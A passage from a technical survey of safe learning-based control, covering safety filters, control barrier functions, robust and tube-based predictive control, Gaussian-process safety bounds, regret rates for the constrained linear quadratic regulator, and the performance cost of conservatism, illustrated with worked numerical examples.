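executed action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × fallback action.

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. At λ = 0.5, the executed action is halfway between the two, and the variance of the learner's random exploration falls to a quarter. The proposal still affects the outcome, so the learner still gets a useful signal. In simulations, the method was about as safe as standard filters and performed as well as or better than other safe learning methods. It also worked on a real cart that balances a pole. But because it changes some safe actions, it is not a perfect filter, and the optimality theorem does not apply to it.

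### Policies with several ways to reach a goal

A learned policy may consider several manoeuvres at once, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. A filter that follows only the preferred one can keep the system safe but prevent it from ever reaching its goal. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) treats the policy's output as a probability distribution over whole trajectories, with one peak for each manoeuvre. The filter chooses the allowed trajectory with the highest probability density under the full distribution. If an obstacle rules out the highest peak, the chosen trajectory may therefore belong to a different manoeuvre.

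They tested the filter on a simulated car with four possible parking places. One alternative filter followed only the most likely manoeuvre. Another filtered all four separately and chose the result with the best short-term return. The table gives successful runs out of 50, for plans that look one or two seconds ahead:

| Filter | Preferred side blocked, 1 s | Blocked, 2 s | Open, 1 s | Open, 2 s |
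|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely manoeuvre only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Each manoeuvre separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Complete distribution | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

None of the filters allowed a collision, so in every failure the car stopped or did not arrive in time. When the preferred side was open and the plan covered two seconds, following only the most likely manoeuvre succeeded slightly more often and had a higher return.

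Jun and Joa do not require plans to end in a safe set, so having a valid plan now does not guarantee that one will exist later. This omission was fairly harmless in their simulation because the car could stop within a single 0.1 s step. For a heavier vehicle, the filter would need a terminal set or a backup policy. They also prove an upper bound on how much the filter can reduce return, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the bound includes a multiplier of about 14,000 and is unlikely to be informative.

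### How people experience interventions

When the task controller is a person, how a filter intervenes can matter as much as how often. A study by Oh, Lidard and colleagues compared two filters that used the same learned safety values, testing 83 drivers in a racing simulator. One filter switched to the fallback policy at the last moment, and the other made the smallest change that satisfied the barrier condition. Each participant drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with one of the filters or none, then another five minutes without help.

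The smooth filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the switching filter, but its average change to the driver's input was smaller, at 0.184 compared with 0.305. Drivers preferred this more frequent, gentler help, although a perfect filter intervenes as rarely as possible. They felt more in control with the smooth filter and found the drive smoother and more satisfying. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety. Compared with driving unaided, the smooth filter reduced accidents and increased satisfaction, with no significant loss in the sense of control.

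The smooth filter did not significantly improve lap times, and Oh, Lidard and colleagues warn that drivers may come to rely on it instead of improving their own skills. It also reacts only to immediate danger, so it does not teach drivers to anticipate problems.

The developers of Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system for fighter jets, ranked its requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From their responses, the developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that it was important for the pilots' trust that they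 could turn the system off and that its recovery manoeuvre matched the one they had learned in training.

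## Keeping constraints while the model is still being learned

The filters and predictive controllers described so far require an accurate model of how the system responds to an input. Engineers can still guarantee safety with an inexact model if they know how wrong it may be. The controller then keeps a margin large enough for every model that is still possible, and reduces the margin as data rule some of those models out.

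Suppose the cart's deceleration under full braking is known only to lie between 1 and 3 m/s². Only the lower end of this range matters here, because stronger brakes stop the cart sooner. At 2 m/s the cart may need v²/(2a) = 4/2 = 2 m to stop, so it has to keep that gap. If data narrow the range to between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s², a gap of 1.11 m is enough. At the true value of 2 m/s², the cart needs 1 m.

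The cart has to brake to narrow the range, and it can do this far from the wall. Suppose each speed reading is off by at most 0.01 m/s. The cart brakes fully for a tenth of a second, and the measured speed drops by 0.2 m/s. The true drop is then between 0.18 and 0.22 m/s, so the braking is between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s². A half-second test with a measured drop of 1 m/s would give a range of 1.96 to 2.04 m/s² and a gap of 1.02 m.

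Most methods for safe learning follow the same steps:

1. Start with a controller that keeps the system safe under every model considered possible.
2. Bound the error of the current model.
3. Tighten the constraints by the largest effect this error could have.
4. Within the tightened constraints, choose inputs that serve the task, reveal more about the system, or both.
5. Update the model with the new data and return to step 2.

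Dean, Tu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* that no safety guarantee is possible without some prior knowledge of the dynamics.

### Bounded errors and tubes

The cart's braking range is a *bounded-error set*, which contains every model that fits the data, given a limit on the measurement error. Further measurements can only remove models from the set, and they never remove the true one if the limit is correct and the system does not change. A controller that is safe for every model in the set is therefore certain to be safe under these assumptions.

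Brunke and colleagues contrast two older traditions. Robust control designs one controller for all disturbances within a bound and then leaves it unchanged. Adaptive control adjusts to conditions as they change, but tends to overfit to the latest observations. Safe learning methods combine the two by keeping a robust controller and updating the bound.

Over a longer plan, small errors can add up. Take the system from the opening example with a disturbance, x⁺ = x + u + w, where w is at most 0.5 in either direction. If the controller follows a fixed plan, the state may be 5 away from it after ten steps. *Tube-based* predictive control prevents this with feedback. It plans states x̄ and inputs ū as if there were no disturbance, and then applies

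u = ū − 0.618(x − x̄).

The deviation e = x − x̄ now follows e⁺ = 0.382e + w. If it starts at zero, it cannot exceed 0.5/0.618, or 0.81, so the state stays inside a tube of that radius around the plan. If the state may not exceed 10, the plan must stay within 9.19. The feedback uses up to 0.5 of the input, so with an input limit of 2, the plan may use only 1.5.

A controller can treat model errors as additional disturbance. Suppose x⁺ = x + bu + w, where the input's strength b is uncertain but lies between 0.9 and 1.1. An input of 2 then adds an error of up to 0.2. The total disturbance can reach 0.7, the tube's radius grows to 1.13, and the plan may use an input of only 1.3. Once data narrow the range of b to between 0.98 and 1.02, the radius falls to 0.87 and the plan may use an input of up to 1.46.

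Dean and colleagues criticise this approach because the assumed disturbance depends on the size of the constraint set. Raising the input limit from 2 to 4 would double the disturbance attributed to model error, even if the controller never used the larger inputs. Their method calculates how the controlled system responds to disturbances and bounds how much the model error can change that response. This bound does not grow with the constraint set, but it depends on the initial state.

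### Gaussian-process bounds

The examples above have one unknown number. If the shape of the dynamics is unknown, researchers often use *Gaussian-process regression*, which estimates a function from noisy measurements. At each point x it gives an estimate μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near the data and larger elsewhere. A *kernel* specifies how closely the function's values at different points are related.

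Safety requires a bound that holds at all points and all times together. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, write it as

|f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ β_t σ_t(x) for all x and all t, with probability at least 1 − δ,

where f is the true function and t counts the measurements. One valid scaling factor is

β_t = B + (R/√λ)·√(2 ln(det(I + K_t/λ)/δ)).

R describes the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the regression, and the matrix K_t contains the kernel values for all pairs of measured points. B is an upper bound on the *RKHS norm* of f, which measures how complicated f is relative to the kernel and is larger for functions that vary more sharply.

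The function f is fixed, and the probability is over the noise in the data. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of repetitions of the whole learning process would produce bounds that are correct everywhere and at all times. In the rest, the bounds may be wrong somewhere, and the theorem does not limit the size of the error.

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses such bounds to tune a machine through trials. Suppose the score of each trial must not fall below zero. If the lower bound on a setting's score is 0.3, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting, then every setting within 0.15 of it is also safe. Among the safe settings, SafeOpt considers those that might be the best and those that might reveal more safe settings, and tries the one whose score is most uncertain. Fiedler and colleagues list robot controllers and deep brain stimulation among the applications of SafeOpt and its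 variants.

### Regret in the constrained linear quadratic regulator

The theory is most precise for linear systems with quadratic costs. The dynamics are x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, where the matrices A and B are unknown and w_t is random. The state x_t and the input u_t must satisfy linear constraints while the controller learns.

Researchers measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the total cost over T steps minus the cost of a benchmark controller that knows A and B from the start:

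Regret = Σ ℓ(x_t, u_t) − T·J*,

where J* is the benchmark's average cost per step. If regret grows like √T, it is about 1,000 after a million steps, or 0.001 per step. If it grows like T^(2/3), it is about 10,000, or 0.01 per step. (These figures leave out constants, and all the rates below leave out logarithmic factors.)

The benchmark is usually the best *linear* controller that respects the constraints. As Li, Das and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, nobody has an efficient way to compute the optimal controller under constraints, even with a known model.

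Learning A and B requires some variation in the inputs. Suppose a one-dimensional system x⁺ = ax + bu + w always receives the input u = −0.618x. The data then determine only a − 0.618b. This equals 0.382 for both (a, b) = (1, 1) and (a, b) = (1.309, 1.5), so no amount of data can distinguish the two pairs.

### Adding safe noise

Dean and colleagues keep the constraints during learning by adding random noise of limited size to a safe controller, u = Kx + η. They design the controller so that the constraints hold for every permitted disturbance, every value of the added noise and every model within the initial error bound. Finding such a controller is a convex optimisation problem, and if it has a solution, the system stays safe throughout the experiment.

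The model error after T steps is roughly proportional to

(size of disturbance / size of added noise) × √((n + d)/T),

where n and d are the numbers of state and input variables. Halving the error takes four times as much data or twice as much noise, but more noise leaves less room for the constraints. In a simulated example with two state variables limited to 8 and an input limited to 4, Dean and colleagues started with model errors of 0.1 and added noise of up to 0.5. As the model improved, the controller could tolerate more noise and operate closer to the constraints.

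After the experiment, a final controller is designed from the improved model. Its relative excess cost has one term that shrinks like 1/√T and another that comes from tightening the constraints. The second term vanishes once the model error is small enough, but only if the optimal controller keeps some distance from the limits. In the example, the tightened problem used in the cost bound had no solution for model errors of 0.05 or more, while errors of 0.03 or less gave nearly optimal performance. The bound covers only the final controller, so it is not a regret bound.

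### Learning without a separate experiment

Li and colleagues let the controller improve during a single run. Their algorithm works in episodes, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each episode, it adds noise to explore, then updates the model and uses the new policy without noise.

The state constraints are tightened by the sum of four terms:

- the effect of the model error,
- the effect of the exploration noise,
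- the error from basing each input on a limited number of past disturbances,
- the effect of changing the policy.

The last term is needed because switching directly between two safe policies can be unsafe. The current state still depends on inputs from the old policy, while the new policy's guarantee assumes that the new policy has been in use all along. The algorithm therefore moves gradually to an intermediate policy that is safe under both the old and new models, and from there to the new policy.

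The inputs always stay within their limits, and with probability at least 1 − p, the states also stay within theirs throughout the run. Li and colleagues assume that the disturbances are bounded, that the true model lies in a known initial set small enough for one controller to stabilise every model in it, and that some linear policy satisfies the constraints with a margin. Under these assumptions, regret grows no faster than T^(2/3).

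This rate comes from balancing two costs. Suppose the controller explores for N of T steps. The noise costs about the same at each of those steps, so exploration costs about N in total. It leaves a model error of about 1/√N. If the best policy runs right at a constraint, the tightening costs an amount proportional to this error at every step, or T/√N overall. For a million steps, leaving out constants, the totals are:

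| Exploration steps | Cost of exploring | Cost of tightening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

The best N is of order T^(2/3), and so is the total cost. If the controller instead added a small amount of noise at every step, the corresponding bound would be of order T^(3/4).

Without constraints, learning adds less regret because the cost is flat near its minimum. A model error of 0.01 then raises the cost per step by about 0.01², or 0.0001, instead of 0.01. The total becomes N + T/N, which is lowest at N = √T, so the regret is of order √T. No algorithm can improve on that rate in general, with or without constraints, since the unconstrained problem is a special case of the constrained one with very loose limits.

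### When constraints help learning

In one dimension, safety does not require a slow regret rate. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) shows that enforcing a constraint can provide "free exploration". In the second part of this work, Schiffer and Janson (2025) prove a regret of order √T.

A *truncated* linear controller follows u = −Kx unless that would put the expected next state outside its limits, in which case it applies just enough input to bring the expected state back to the limit. If a = b = 1, K = 0.2 and the expected next state has to stay between −1 and 4, the input at x = 3 is −0.6. At x = −3, the linear rule would give an input of 0.6 and an expected next state of −2.4, so the controller applies 2 instead. Because the inputs follow two different rules, the data are enough to tell a from b without any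 added noise.

If the constraints often affect the controller, it learns quickly without giving up performance. The model error after t steps is then about 1/√t, which adds up to about 2√T over T steps. If the constraints rarely affect the controller, the problem is almost unconstrained, and the usual √T rate applies.

A benchmark of truncated linear controllers is also more demanding than one of purely linear controllers. If the disturbance in the example can reach 3 in either direction, a linear controller needs K of at least 0.75 to respect the lower limit of −1, and it has to react just as strongly on the upper side, where 0.43 would be enough. A truncated controller can use K = 0.2, which is the best unconstrained value if the cost is x² + 20u², and intervene only near a limit. With unbounded disturbances, the only safe linear controller cancels the whole state at every step. A learning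 algorithm can therefore have low regret against the best safe linear controller and still have a high cost.

### The √T result in several dimensions

Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, achieve the √T rate with any number of state and input variables. They replace the hard constraints with chance constraints, which limit the probability of a violation. Because the disturbances are normally distributed, each chance constraint becomes a limit on a variance once the system has settled. For example, if a quantity with mean zero may exceed 2 with probability at most 5%, its standard deviation can be at most 2/1.645, or about 1.22.

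The algorithm therefore plans in terms of the *covariance matrix* of the states and inputs, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. After an initial period of exploration, it repeats these steps:

1. Estimate A and B from the data.
2. Find the covariance with the lowest cost among those that some plausible model would allow. This choice is optimistic and may be unsafe.
3. Mix it with the covariance of a known safe policy, using as little of the safe one as the error bound permits.
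4. Move slowly towards the result, and begin again once the data contain substantially more information.

Exploration adds less excess cost here because it is tied to the task. An optimistic plan needs a large correction only if it uses combinations of states and inputs that the algorithm knows little about. Trying the corrected plan then provides data about these combinations, which makes later corrections smaller. Hutchinson and colleagues prove that the corrections add a total excess cost of order √T. The initial exploration, the slow changes of policy, a small permanent tightening of the constraints and random variation in the costs each add an amount of at most the same order.

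The main assumptions are that the disturbances affect every state variable, that the size of A and B has a known limit, and that a known linear controller stabilises the system and satisfies the constraints with some margin. The bound applies only to sufficiently long runs, and both the required length and the constant in front of √T can be large if the margin is small.

| Work | Disturbances | Constraint guarantee | Excess cost |
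|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | Bounded | During the experiment, always, if the initial error bound is correct | Order 1/√T per step, final controller only |
| Li and colleagues | Bounded | Inputs always; states for the whole run with probability 1 − p | Regret of order T^(2/3) |
| Schiffer and Janson | Bounded or unbounded, one dimension | Expected next state within limits for the whole run, with high probability | Regret of order √T |
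| Hutchinson and colleagues | Normal | Each constraint at each step with probability 1 − δ | Regret of order √T |

The last guarantee applies to each step separately, so with δ = 0.05 a constraint may be violated in 5% of steps. The 2026 theorem therefore does not show that √T is possible for hard constraints in several dimensions.

### Nonlinear systems

Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2022), in *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions*, combine a learned model with a barrier condition that lets the margin h shrink by at most a fraction η per step. If the model error can reduce the margin by a further ε per step, then

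h(next) ≥ (1 − η)h(now) − ε,

so h can fall to about −ε/η. With η = 0.1, an error of 1 cm per step can add up to a violation of 10 cm. Random noise needs a separate allowance. For two state variables, 1,000 steps and a failure probability of 1%, their formula requires 7 cm for noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm. They tested the method in simulations of a wheeled robot and an inverted pendulum.

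Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use Gaussian-process bounds to explore without resetting the system. Every plan must satisfy the constraints and end in a known safe set under all models within the bounds. The plan must also reach a state where the uncertainty is large under at least one of these models. The real system then either reaches that state and provides useful data, or ends up somewhere else, which is also informative because it shows that the model was wrong along the way.

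With probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays safe at all times and learns a nearly optimal policy in finite time. The guarantee of near-optimality covers only policies that the controller can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. Suppose the controller can safely pass an obstacle on the left but hasn't yet verified that the right side is safe. It may never find a better route on the right if every gradual change from one route to the other leads through the obstacle.

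Learning the dynamics everywhere would be wasteful, so the SageDynX algorithm explores only until two estimates are close: the highest reward that any plausible model would allow, and a reward that a safe plan is sure to achieve. During exploration, the controller always has a safe way back to the known safe set but normally does not need to use it. Prajapat and colleagues, who developed SageDynX, applied it to car racing and to drone flight with aerodynamic effects, and report rapid convergence without loss of safety.

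Computing predictions for every plausible model can take too long for real-time control. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) reduces the computation by adding a single number to the prediction model to track how far the true state may be from the predicted one. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) instead corrects a simple linear model with a Gaussian process and chooses each input with a quadratic program. This method had no observed constraint violations on a polynomial test system or a process with three connected tanks, but hardware tests remain future work.

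### When the error bound is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the error bound. Suppose the cart has learned on a dry floor that it can brake at 1.8 m/s² or more, but a wet patch allows only 1.5 m/s². If it is travelling at 2 m/s, it will brake too late and hit the wall at about 0.8 m/s. More data from the dry floor would have made the collision worse, because the cart would have started braking later.

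Gaussian-process methods have a subtler version of this problem. The theoretical value of β is often so large that the algorithm can't explore at all, so programmers choose a smaller one. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of used a smaller value, typically 2, 3 or 4. For a function with a norm of 10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula above gives a β of 13.9 after a single measurement.

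One experiment tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with these properties, using 10,000 data sets for each. On average, the bounds were wrong somewhere for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, though this number varied widely between functions. A second experiment ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, and 2,862 of those runs tried at least one unsafe setting.

Using the correct formula does not fully solve the problem, because the formula still requires the norm limit B. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), this limit cannot currently be derived from ordinary engineering knowledge. If B is too low, the algorithm may try unsafe settings, and if it is too high, exploration becomes overly cautious. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from data instead. Fiedler and colleagues object to estimating any such limit during operation, because the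 first trials have to be safe before much data is available.

The alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on a limit on the noise and a limit on how fast the function can change. If a trial has a measured score of 0.3, the noise is at most 0.1, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit, then every setting within 0.1 of the one tried is safe. The Gaussian process only helps to choose among the safe settings, so errors in it cannot cause a violation. Engineers still have to know the two limits, but both have a direct physical meaning. In several of the simulated comparisons, LoSBO performed better than existing methods.

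*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) allows for errors in the model and controls how often violations occur. The algorithm becomes more cautious after violations and less cautious after safe trials, which keeps the violation rate near a chosen target, set at 30% in one experiment. A rate that high may be acceptable if a failure only wastes a trial, as when a robot falls over without damage, but not if the robot could injure someone.

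## What caution costs in performance

Wide margins for model error slow a controller down, but a controller with an exact model can also be slower than it needs to be. The constraint rules out some cheap behaviour, and no safe controller can avoid that loss. A controller may also avoid behaviour that would in fact have been safe, and engineers call the performance lost this way *conservatism*. Let J_free be the lowest cost without the constraint, J_safe the lowest cost of any safe policy, and J the cost of the controller in use. Then

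J − J_free = (J_safe − J_free) + (J − J_safe),

where the first bracket is the price of the constraint and the second is the conservatism. A policy that learns inside a perfect safety filter can eventually bring the conservatism to zero, but most filters are not perfect.

### Timing the cart

Suppose the cart is 10 m from the wall, already moving at its top speed of 2 m/s, and must reach a mark 0.1 m from the wall as soon as possible. At a constant 2 m/s it reaches the mark in 4.95 s, but it can't stop in time and hits the wall. The fastest safe policy keeps the top speed until the gap is 1 m and then brakes fully, which moves the state along the edge of the maximal safe set. The cart then passes the mark at 0.63 m/s after 5.18 s, so the constraint adds 0.23 s.

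A simpler rule limits the speed to γ times the gap. This is the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h) with h = d and α(h) = γh:

| Rule | Slows down from | Strongest braking | Time to the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 m/s | – | None | 4.95 s, then a crash |
| Edge of the maximal safe set | 1 m | 2 m/s² | 5.18 s |
| γ = 2 | 1 m | 4 m/s² | 5.65 s, but the brakes are too weak |
| γ = 1 | 2 m | 2 m/s² | 7.0 s |
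| γ = 0.5 | 4 m | 1 m/s² | 10.4 s |

With γ = 1, the conservatism adds 1.8 s, nearly eight times as much as the constraint itself adds. A steeper α (a larger γ) lets the cart keep its speed for longer but leaves it less distance in which to brake. At the speed limit v = γd, the speed must fall γ times as fast as the gap d shrinks, so the cart must brake at γv. At 2 m/s this is 2γ m/s², which is more than the cart's brakes can deliver if γ is above 1.

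Kim tested this trade-off by simulating a vehicle with a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² among ten round obstacles. The controller applied the barrier condition twice, with the same rate each time, and Kim ran each setting 100 times. With rates of 1 or 2 per second, no runs ended in a collision at any top speed from 1 to 5 m/s. With a rate of 3, about 30% of runs ended in a collision at top speeds of 2 m/s or more. With a rate of 5 and a top speed of 3 m/s, 82% did. Kim did not record travel times, so the results cover only safety.

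### Size and shape of the safe set

On a plot of gaps up to 10 m and speeds up to 2 m/s, the maximal safe set covers 96.7% of the area, and the set allowed by γ = 1 covers 90%. The set of states from which the cart could stop by braking at only 0.67 m/s² also covers 90%. A cart that follows the edge of this set starts slowing down 3 m from the wall, a metre earlier than with γ = 1, but reaches the mark in 5.95 s instead of 7.0 s. With γ = 1, the cart loses most of its time close to the wall. At the mark its speed limit is only 0.1 m/s, although it could still stop from 0.63 m/s.

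Even a larger safe set is useless if it excludes states that the task requires. If the cart must always be able to stop half a metre from the wall, the set covers 91.7% of the area, but the cart never reaches the mark.

### Tuning α

The conflict between speed and braking comes from using the margin d, which leaves out the braking limit that b = d − v²/4 includes. With b as the margin, the condition db/dt ≥ −kb requires braking at 2(1 − kb/v), which never exceeds 2 m/s² inside the safe set, however large k is. The cart needs 6.5 s with k = 1 and 5.4 s with k = 2, and the time approaches 5.18 s as k grows. Since the set is already the maximal one, all the remaining conservatism comes from α.

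Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, do the same for any linear system with a convex control-invariant set around its target. Their margin h is 1 at the target and 0 at the edge of the set, and falls in proportion as the state moves outwards. At each step the filter requires

h(next) ≥ (1 − s)·h(now), with s between 0 and 1.

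At least one permitted input always satisfies this condition. If the set and the inputs shrink by the same factor, the smaller set is also control invariant, so a system on the edge of any scaled copy can stay within that copy. The filter acts only at the edge of the full set when s = 1, but acts early and gently when s is small.

On a real electric motor, lowering s from 1 to 0.2 made the corrections earlier and smoother. The filter needed at most 28 microseconds of each 150-microsecond time step. Values of s can be compared only between controllers with the same time step. With s = 0.05, the margin can fall to 36% of its starting value in 20 steps. That takes one second for a controller with 50-millisecond steps but 3 milliseconds on the motor.

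When a controller applies the barrier condition twice, a steeper α can make it more cautious. Xu and Alrifaee (2025), in *High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a robot passing an obstacle with many combinations of the two rates, λ₁ and λ₂. When λ₂ was below 5.3, raising λ₁ lowered the robot's average speed. A larger λ₁ makes the second margin, dh/dt + λ₁h, larger at the start, and a small λ₂ then lets the controller reduce that margin only slowly.

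The choice of λ₁ can strongly affect the lowest margin the controller allows. In one example, h starts at 95.8 and falls at 200 per second. With λ₂ = 0.5, the formula for this margin gives a lowest allowed value after one second of 12.1 if λ₁ is 2.1 and 48.4 if λ₁ is 10.

In *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, Morton and Pavone (2025) recommend starting with rates of 1 for robot arms and raising them until fast movements almost reach the speed or torque limits. This uses most of the arm's strength but does not prove that a permitted input always exists.

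They also found that performance depends on how the filter measures its corrections. If it minimises the change in joint motion when the task is to move the hand, the arm stays safe but the hand moves unnecessarily. If it minimises only the change in hand motion, the other joints drift. Their filter therefore accounts for both.

### Sources of conservatism and their remedies

| Source | Example with the cart | Remedy |
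|---|---|---|
| Safe set too small | Speed may never exceed the gap | Compute a larger set |
| α too shallow | Braking from 3 m when 1 m is enough | A steeper or adaptive α |
| Endless guarantee for a finite task | Braking for a gate that will open in time | A time-varying set |
| Worst-case disturbances | Always assuming a wet floor | A margin that fades away from the edge |

Engineers often accept a small safe set because the maximal one takes too long to compute. For a chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, Wabersich and colleagues computed an approximate safe set in about a second, while a standard method for the maximal set had not finished after 24 hours.

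An adaptive α can be steep when there is room and shallow otherwise. *TTCBF* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive versions of a barrier in eight-second simulations. The adaptive version followed the desired speed more closely and used less control effort at every setting tested.

A safe set doesn't need to guarantee safety forever if the danger ends at a known time. Suppose a gate blocks the track 10 m ahead of a cart and opens after 4.9 s. At 2 m/s, the cart reaches the gate after 5 s and doesn't need to brake, but a fixed safe set would make it brake 1 m before the gate. A time-varying set also includes states that are safe because the gate will be open when the cart arrives. But if the gate opens late, the cart may no longer be able to stop in time.

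Time-varying safe sets can also require more caution. Kim points out that a moving obstacle changes the margin at a rate the controller cannot influence. The safety guarantee therefore requires an assumption about the obstacle, such as a maximum speed, and enough control authority to compensate for its motion.

*Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (Li, Chen and Dimarogonas, 2026) studies a barrier condition for systems with disturbances. The condition adds a margin that is largest at the edge of the safe set and shrinks as the barrier function h grows. The controller is therefore cautious near the edge but does not guard against every possible disturbance when the system is far inside the set.

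### Measures of conservatism

*Excess cost* is the most direct measure, but it depends on the baseline. In the opening example, where moves are limited to 2, each deviation e from the linear quadratic regulator's move adds (1 + P)e², or 2.618e², to the total cost. From x = 10, the trimmed moves deviate by 4.18, 2.94, 1.71 and 0.47, which adds 76.7 and raises the total from 161.8 to 238.5. None of this increase is due to conservatism, because trimming was the best policy under the limit. Measuring conservatism requires J_safe, which is usually known only for problems small enough to solve exactly.

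*Set volume* is the share of the maximal safe set that the controller can use. It ignores the set's shape and is hard to interpret in many dimensions. In the pendulum example, Wabersich and colleagues scaled the set to 90% of its size in every direction so that the filter could also recover from states just outside it. The same scaling in ten dimensions would leave only 35% of the volume.

Researchers also count how often a filter intervenes or add up its corrections. The frequency of intervention can be measured without knowing the best safe policy, but it can be misleading, since one late emergency stop may reduce performance more than many small corrections. Xu and Alrifaee use average speed, while *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (2025) uses the smallest margin in a run. *Neural Barriers* (2026) reports the smallest margin together with the average distance from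 obstacles and the share of time in violation, which helps to distinguish an efficient controller from a reckless one.

*Gradient similarity* measures whether safety and performance call for inputs in the same direction. *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a safeguard input to the input that would be optimal without constraints. The measure, ρ, is the cosine of the angle between these two inputs after each is weighted by its control cost. It is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. The cart can only speed up or slow down, so ρ is always 1 or −1 when both inputs are nonzero. A robot that can steer may also get past an obstacle with a sideways push, for which ρ = 0.

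Their controller splits the safeguard into a part along the optimal input and a part at right angles to it, and removes a fraction μ of the first part. At a given state, this multiplies the rate of excess cost by

1 − ρ²(2μ − μ²).

With ρ = −0.8 and μ = 0.5, the factor is 0.52, so the performance loss from the safeguard is about half as large. With ρ = 0, the loss is not reduced.

The strength of the safeguard, set by a gain, also affects performance. In a simulation with a speed limit of 15 m/s and 100 updates per second, a gain of 0.1 was too weak to keep the robot within the limit. A gain of 50 made its acceleration oscillate near the limit, and a gain of 500 kept the motion smooth but unnecessarily slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore let the gain fall over time and rise again when the system is near the edge of the safe set or far from its target. In simulations of a robot crossing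 an area with obstacles, the adaptive controller with μ = 0.5 had a clearly lower total cost than one with a fixed gain and μ = 0, from all four starting points.

### Experiments that vary caution

In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026), a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The planner worked in a compressed representation of the arm's positions, and each step could reduce the value of a learned barrier function by at most a set fraction. A run counted as a success only if the hand ended within 10 mm of the target and a separate geometric check found no collision, so too much or too little caution lowered the score.

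Ravula and Ramesh varied α from 0 to 1 and got the best results with values between 0.10 and 0.20. Lower values can make the planner stall near obstacles. Higher values allow steps so large that the linear approximation behind each correction becomes inaccurate, which leads to collisions. The barrier planner succeeded in 75.6% of runs with a fixed obstacle, 12 percentage points more than the best of 35 versions with a collision classifier, but in only 33% of runs with random obstacles. Ravula and Ramesh attribute this drop to training data from a planner that ignored obstacles, so the corrected planner visited states that the barrier had not been trained on.

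Other experiments suggest that α matters less when something else is the main problem. In an ablation in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), changing the decay rate moved the return by up to 330 but the violation rate by less than half a percentage point. In a path-tracking task with a simulated quadrotor, adding barriers on yaw and pitch had a clearer effect, reducing the number of violating steps by about a third and lowering the return by 13.

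*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested rates from 1 to 50 per second on a simulated humanoid whose controller used a simplified model of its body. With an ordinary barrier, about half the runs ended in a collision at every rate. Adding a margin for the simplified model's errors, at one setting, prevented all collisions up to a rate of 30. Above 30, the commands became jittery near the edge of the safe set and collisions returned.

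Random noise is another reason to stay away from the edge of the safe set. *Approximate constrained stochastic optimal control via parameterized input inference* (2025) uses a barrier in which a larger γ means more caution, the reverse of the cart example. In 50 simulations of a wheeled robot, violations fell from 56 at γ = 2 to 11 at γ = 5 and zero at γ = 10 or more. The robot also passed farther from the obstacle as γ increased.

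### When more caution lowers safety

A shallow α reduces the braking needed inside the safe set, but it also shrinks the set, so the system may be outside it. Suppose the cart is moving at 2 m/s when an obstacle appears 3 m ahead. It can stop with 2 m to spare, but the rule with γ = 0.5 allows only 1.5 m/s at this distance. If the controller uses the margin 0.5d − v and must restore it at a rate of 3 per second, the cart must brake at 2.5 m/s². Its limit is 2 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution even though the cart is in no danger. The cart's behavior then depends on the fallback. A similar problem can occur in predictive control, where a larger buffer around a learned terminal set can make the solver unstable.

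Margins for disturbances can also require more than the actuators can deliver. With γ = 1 and the margin d − v, the cart needs all of its braking at top speed on the edge of the set, so none is left to counter disturbances. With γ = 0.5, it needs only 1 m/s² there and can keep another 1 m/s² in reserve.

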